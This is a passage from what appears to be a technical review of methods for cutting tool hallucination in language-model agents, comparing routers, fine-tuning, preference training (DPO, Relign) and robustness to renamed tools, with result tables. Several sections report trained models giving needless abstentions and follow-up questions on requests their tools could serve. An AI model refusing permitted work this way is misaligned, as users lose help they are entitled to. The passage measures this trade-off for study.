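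The check uses a sentence encoder to compare the meaning of the request with the descriptions of the actions. Given one reworded request that the device could serve and one that it couldn't, the encoder ranked the pair correctly 81% of the time, compared with 70% for the best classifier built on the ranking scores.

The retained version also asks the user to confirm uncertain choices. It sent 9 of the 150 impossible requests to a local action. It used 278 megabytes of memory and took about 14 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, while a language model with 4 billion parameters took 1,111 milliseconds on a graphics card to choose among five actions.

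In exchange, the router asked the user a question on about 20% of requests, and it unnecessarily sent at least 83 of the other 450 requests to the server. The confirmation results come from a simulated user who always recognises the right action. Real users would make mistakes, and some would tire of the questions.

Lee measured where requests were sent but did not measure what the assistant wrote. The router can prevent a made-up answer only if a rejected request never reaches the small model. In Lee's design, a fixed rule sorts rejected requests into conversation and requests for the server. If the rule misclassifies the pollen question as conversation, the model can still make up a count. A device with no server would need a fixed reply, such as "I can't look that up." A tester should check the final reply for both kinds of rejected request.

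### Fine-tuning and preference training

Retraining takes more work, but it can teach the model which kind of reply to give. Ross and colleagues built a training set the same way as the When2Call test, but with requests from a different collection, and tried two training methods on Minitron models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

The first method was supervised fine-tuning on the correct replies. The best mixture had two examples involving a tool call for every one in which the model declined or asked a question. The second method took a model fine-tuned on ordinary tool-calling data and trained it on pairs of replies. Half of the pairs matched a correct reply with one of the wrong type, such as a made-up answer where the model should have abstained. The other half matched a correct tool call with a damaged one, to preserve the model's skill with tools.

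The two methods are alternatives, so the last two columns of the table show separate models, each compared with the same baseline. All counts come from choices among prepared replies.

| Result for the 8B model | Ordinary tool data | When2Call fine-tuning | When2Call preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing tool: direct answers (of 1,295) | 181 | 121 | 90 |
| Missing tool: wrong tool calls | 537 | 282 | 106 |
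| Missing tool: correct abstentions | 218 | 520 | 850 |
| Missing detail: correct follow-up questions (of 1,062) | 288 | 752 | 681 |
| Tool available: correct calls (of 1,295) | 1,261 | 1,143 | 992 |
| Tool available: needless follow-up questions | 20 | 132 | 148 |
| Tool available: needless abstentions | 7 | 9 | 138 |

Preference training cut the direct-answer rate on missing-tool questions from 14.0% to 6.9% and nearly quadrupled correct abstentions. Wrong tool calls fell by 80%, and the model did not replace them with made-up answers.

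Both trained models did worse than the baseline on requests that the tools could serve. The baseline chose the correct call for 97% of these requests, the fine-tuned model for 88% and the preference-trained model for 77%. Fine-tuning mostly added needless questions, and preference training also added needless abstentions.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what users ask. With the earlier mix of 900 requests that can be served, 50 that lack a detail and 50 that need a missing tool, the rates in the table imply about 898 correct replies from the baseline, 850 from the fine-tuned model and 754 from the preference-trained model. If impossible and incomplete requests are equally common, preference training gives more correct replies than the baseline only when they make up more than about a third of all requests. For fine-tuning, the threshold is about a fifth. A developer who considers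 a made-up answer much worse than a needless refusal would accept a lower threshold.

In that example, preference training might increase the total number of made-up answers, from about 13 to 16. Direct answers to requests that the tools could serve rose from 7 to 17 of 1,295. Chance may explain part of that rise, but if it held across the example's 900 such requests, it would outweigh the improvement on the other requests.

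The BFCL scores look much better for preference training:

| BFCL score | Ordinary tool data | When2Call fine-tuning | When2Call preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model, correct calls | 62.2% | 57.5% | 62.5% |
| 8B model, no call when no tool fits | 36.3% | 61.0% | 78.1% |
| 4B model, correct calls | 57.9% | 51.7% | 54.0% |
| 4B model, no call when no tool fits | 41.1% | 67.5% | 77.4% |

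Ross and colleagues conclude from these scores that preference training gives a better balance than fine-tuning. The 8B model's share of correct calls on BFCL didn't fall, which seems to contradict its loss of 269 correct calls on When2Call. One possible reason is that the model writes its own calls in BFCL, and it might write a good call even when it gives a prepared call a lower probability than a prepared refusal. Another is that the pairs with damaged calls improved its calls enough to hide some needless refusals. A developer can check for needless refusals by letting the model reply freely to requests that the tools can serve and counting how often it refuses.

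BFCL's irrelevance test doesn't use When2Call's prepared replies, so the drop in wrong calls on that test can't come from learning the wording of those replies.

Each training run took three to four hours on eight machines with eight H100 graphics cards each, or roughly 190 to 260 card-hours. Ross and colleagues also tried an easier way to make examples, pairing tools at random with unrelated questions. Training on these examples improved the 4B model's When2Call score but made it call tools too rarely. They found that later training for general helpfulness made such overcaution worse, so a developer should repeat the tests after every training stage, not just the one that teaches abstention.

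### Preference training on a reasoning model

*The Reasoning Trap* applied a related method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), to the model that had barely responded to an instruction. In one set of paired preferred and rejected replies, the necessary tool was missing, and the model was trained to say so rather than make up the tool and its output. In the other set, the tool was available, and the model was trained to call it rather than decline.

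For a preferred reply *y*⁺ and a rejected reply *y*⁻, DPO minimises this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β[(log P(*y*⁺) − log P(*y*⁻)) − (log P₀(*y*⁺) − log P₀(*y*⁻))])

P is the probability under the model being trained, and P₀ is the probability under a frozen copy made before training. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the training responds to a change. The loss falls as the model favours the preferred reply more than the frozen copy does.

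The loss can fall while the model is still more likely to make up an answer than to abstain. Suppose an abstention about the pollen count starts with a log-probability of −48 and a made-up count with −20. If training moves them to −40 and −25, the gap narrows by 13. With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.24, but the made-up count is still far more probable. A developer should therefore check the model's replies rather than rely on the training loss.

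DPO reduced hallucinations much more than the instruction did, but it also cost the model some of its skill with tools:

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | No tools listed | Distractor tool listed | Tool-task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to reason and use tools | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| The same, with the added instruction | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
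| The same, with DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

DPO removed a little over 60% of the increase in hallucination that the reasoning training had caused on both tasks, but also about half of the gain in tool skill. The final model is still better at tool tasks than the original, but it also hallucinates more.

*The Reasoning Trap* describes the loss of skill as unavoidable, but it tested only one instruction and one form of preference training on one model, which is too little evidence for that claim. The 8B Minitron model kept its BFCL score for correct calls after preference training, so the loss seems to depend on the model, the training pairs and the test.

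### Adding actions for asking and for changing tools

A third training method, called Relign, gives the model explicit alternatives to a tool call. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment*, added one action for changing tools and another for talking to the user. The training has two stages:

1. **Fine-tuning:** the model learns the new actions from 10,000 ToolBench tasks. The researchers left 4,000 unchanged, replaced the tools in 3,000 and removed a parameter value from 3,000.
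2. **Preference training:** the model attempts the tasks, producing ten candidate actions at each step. GPT-4o sorts them into correct calls, the new actions and hallucinated calls. DPO then teaches the model to prefer a correct call to a new action, and a new action to a hallucinated call.

The next table shows the share of tool calls that were hallucinated, averaged over tasks. Hallucinated calls include calls to unsuitable or nonexistent tools, repeated calls, badly formed calls and calls with invented arguments.

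| Model | Baseline | Fine-tuning only | DPO only | Relign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% | 23.4% | 46.1% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.2% | 25.7% | 45.4% | 17.6% |
| ToolLLaMA 7B | 56.5% | 29.0% | 41.1% | 18.3% |

Fine-tuning accounts for most of the gain. DPO alone barely improved the Llama and Qwen models, probably because they rarely produced the new actions before fine-tuning, so there were few good examples to prefer.

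Task success, the share of tasks completed without a hallucinated result, rose with Relign from 65.3% to 77.2% for Llama and from 65.1% to 73.0% for Qwen. Nearly two-thirds of the test tasks had a missing parameter or the wrong tools, which favours a cautious model, but Xu and colleagues report improvement on the unaltered tasks too. The baseline Llama and Qwen models had trained on only 5,000 ToolBench examples, so some of the gain could come from extra training.

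This measure does not catch made-up direct answers. A task with no tool calls gets a hallucination rate of zero, so a model that made up every answer without calling a tool would get a perfect score. The task-success figure gives some protection, because the judge should fail a made-up answer to an impossible request, but a developer using Relign should still label the text replies separately.

The main added work is building the preference data, which requires ten samples at every step of 10,000 tasks and a GPT-4o grade for each sample. This produced 14,000 to 19,000 preference pairs per model. Adding more ordinary tool-calling data was no substitute, since going from 1,000 to 5,000 examples improved task success but left the hallucination rate about the same or slightly higher.

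### When the tools change

A remedy may work only on tools like those used to tune it. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* tested five methods in late 2026. Three of them, including Relign, retrain the model, and the other two adjust its hidden states as it runs. The researchers tuned each method on one set of tools, then changed the tools' names, descriptions or parameters, but not what the tools do. In another version, they added distractor tools with similar names.

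The table gives Relign's error rates. The rates in the first three rows and the distractor row include only choices of a wrong or nonexistent tool. The rates in the other two rows also include wrong arguments.

| Tools in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B, before | Llama 3.1 8B, after | Qwen3.5 9B, before | Qwen3.5 9B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.7% | 14.6% | 19.4% | 10.3% |
| Equivalent tool with a new name | 50.4% | 55.2% | 47.5% | 51.0% |
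| New description | 31.5% | 34.1% | 29.3% | 32.1% |
| New parameter names | 46.1% | 44.7% | 43.4% | 42.8% |
| All three changed | 59.6% | 64.2% | 56.8% | 62.2% |
| Similar distractors added | 38.0% | 41.3% | 36.0% | 37.9% |

The other four methods showed the same pattern. On average, the five methods cut the error rate by 8 percentage points on the original tools but raised it by 2.7 points on each altered version. No method lowered the average error rate over all six versions, though none raised it by more than 2 points.

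The researchers traced the problem to the models' habit of using particular tool names. They removed the tool list and asked each model ten times to call a tool for the same request. The most common name appeared in 61% to 78% of attempts, depending on the model. Models made more errors when the listed tool's name differed from the one they habitually used. All five methods strengthened these habits, and the methods that strengthened them most also raised the average error rate most.

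A sixth method, EscapeGuard, uses the model's hidden states to detect a conflict between the habit and the listed tools, then increases the model's attention to the tools' names and descriptions. This lowered the average error rate from 41.4% to 17.2% for the Llama model and from 38.7% to 15.6% for the Qwen model, but made replies 4% to 6% slower. The method requires access to the model's internals, so it can be used with open models but not with most hosted ones.

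The prompt listed a correct tool in all six versions, so an error meant a wrong call, not a failure to abstain. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about hallucinated direct answers, and they don't show that training on When2Call would stop working when the tools change. But the same risk exists, because a model could learn to decline questions about pollen without learning to compare a question with the tool list.

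To test for this, a developer can keep some tools and subjects out of the training data and measure the direct-answer rate on only those. The developer can also rename the tools and add a pollen tool to some prompts. A model that has learned to check the tool list will call the pollen tool when it is listed, whatever its name, and decline the pollen question when it is not.
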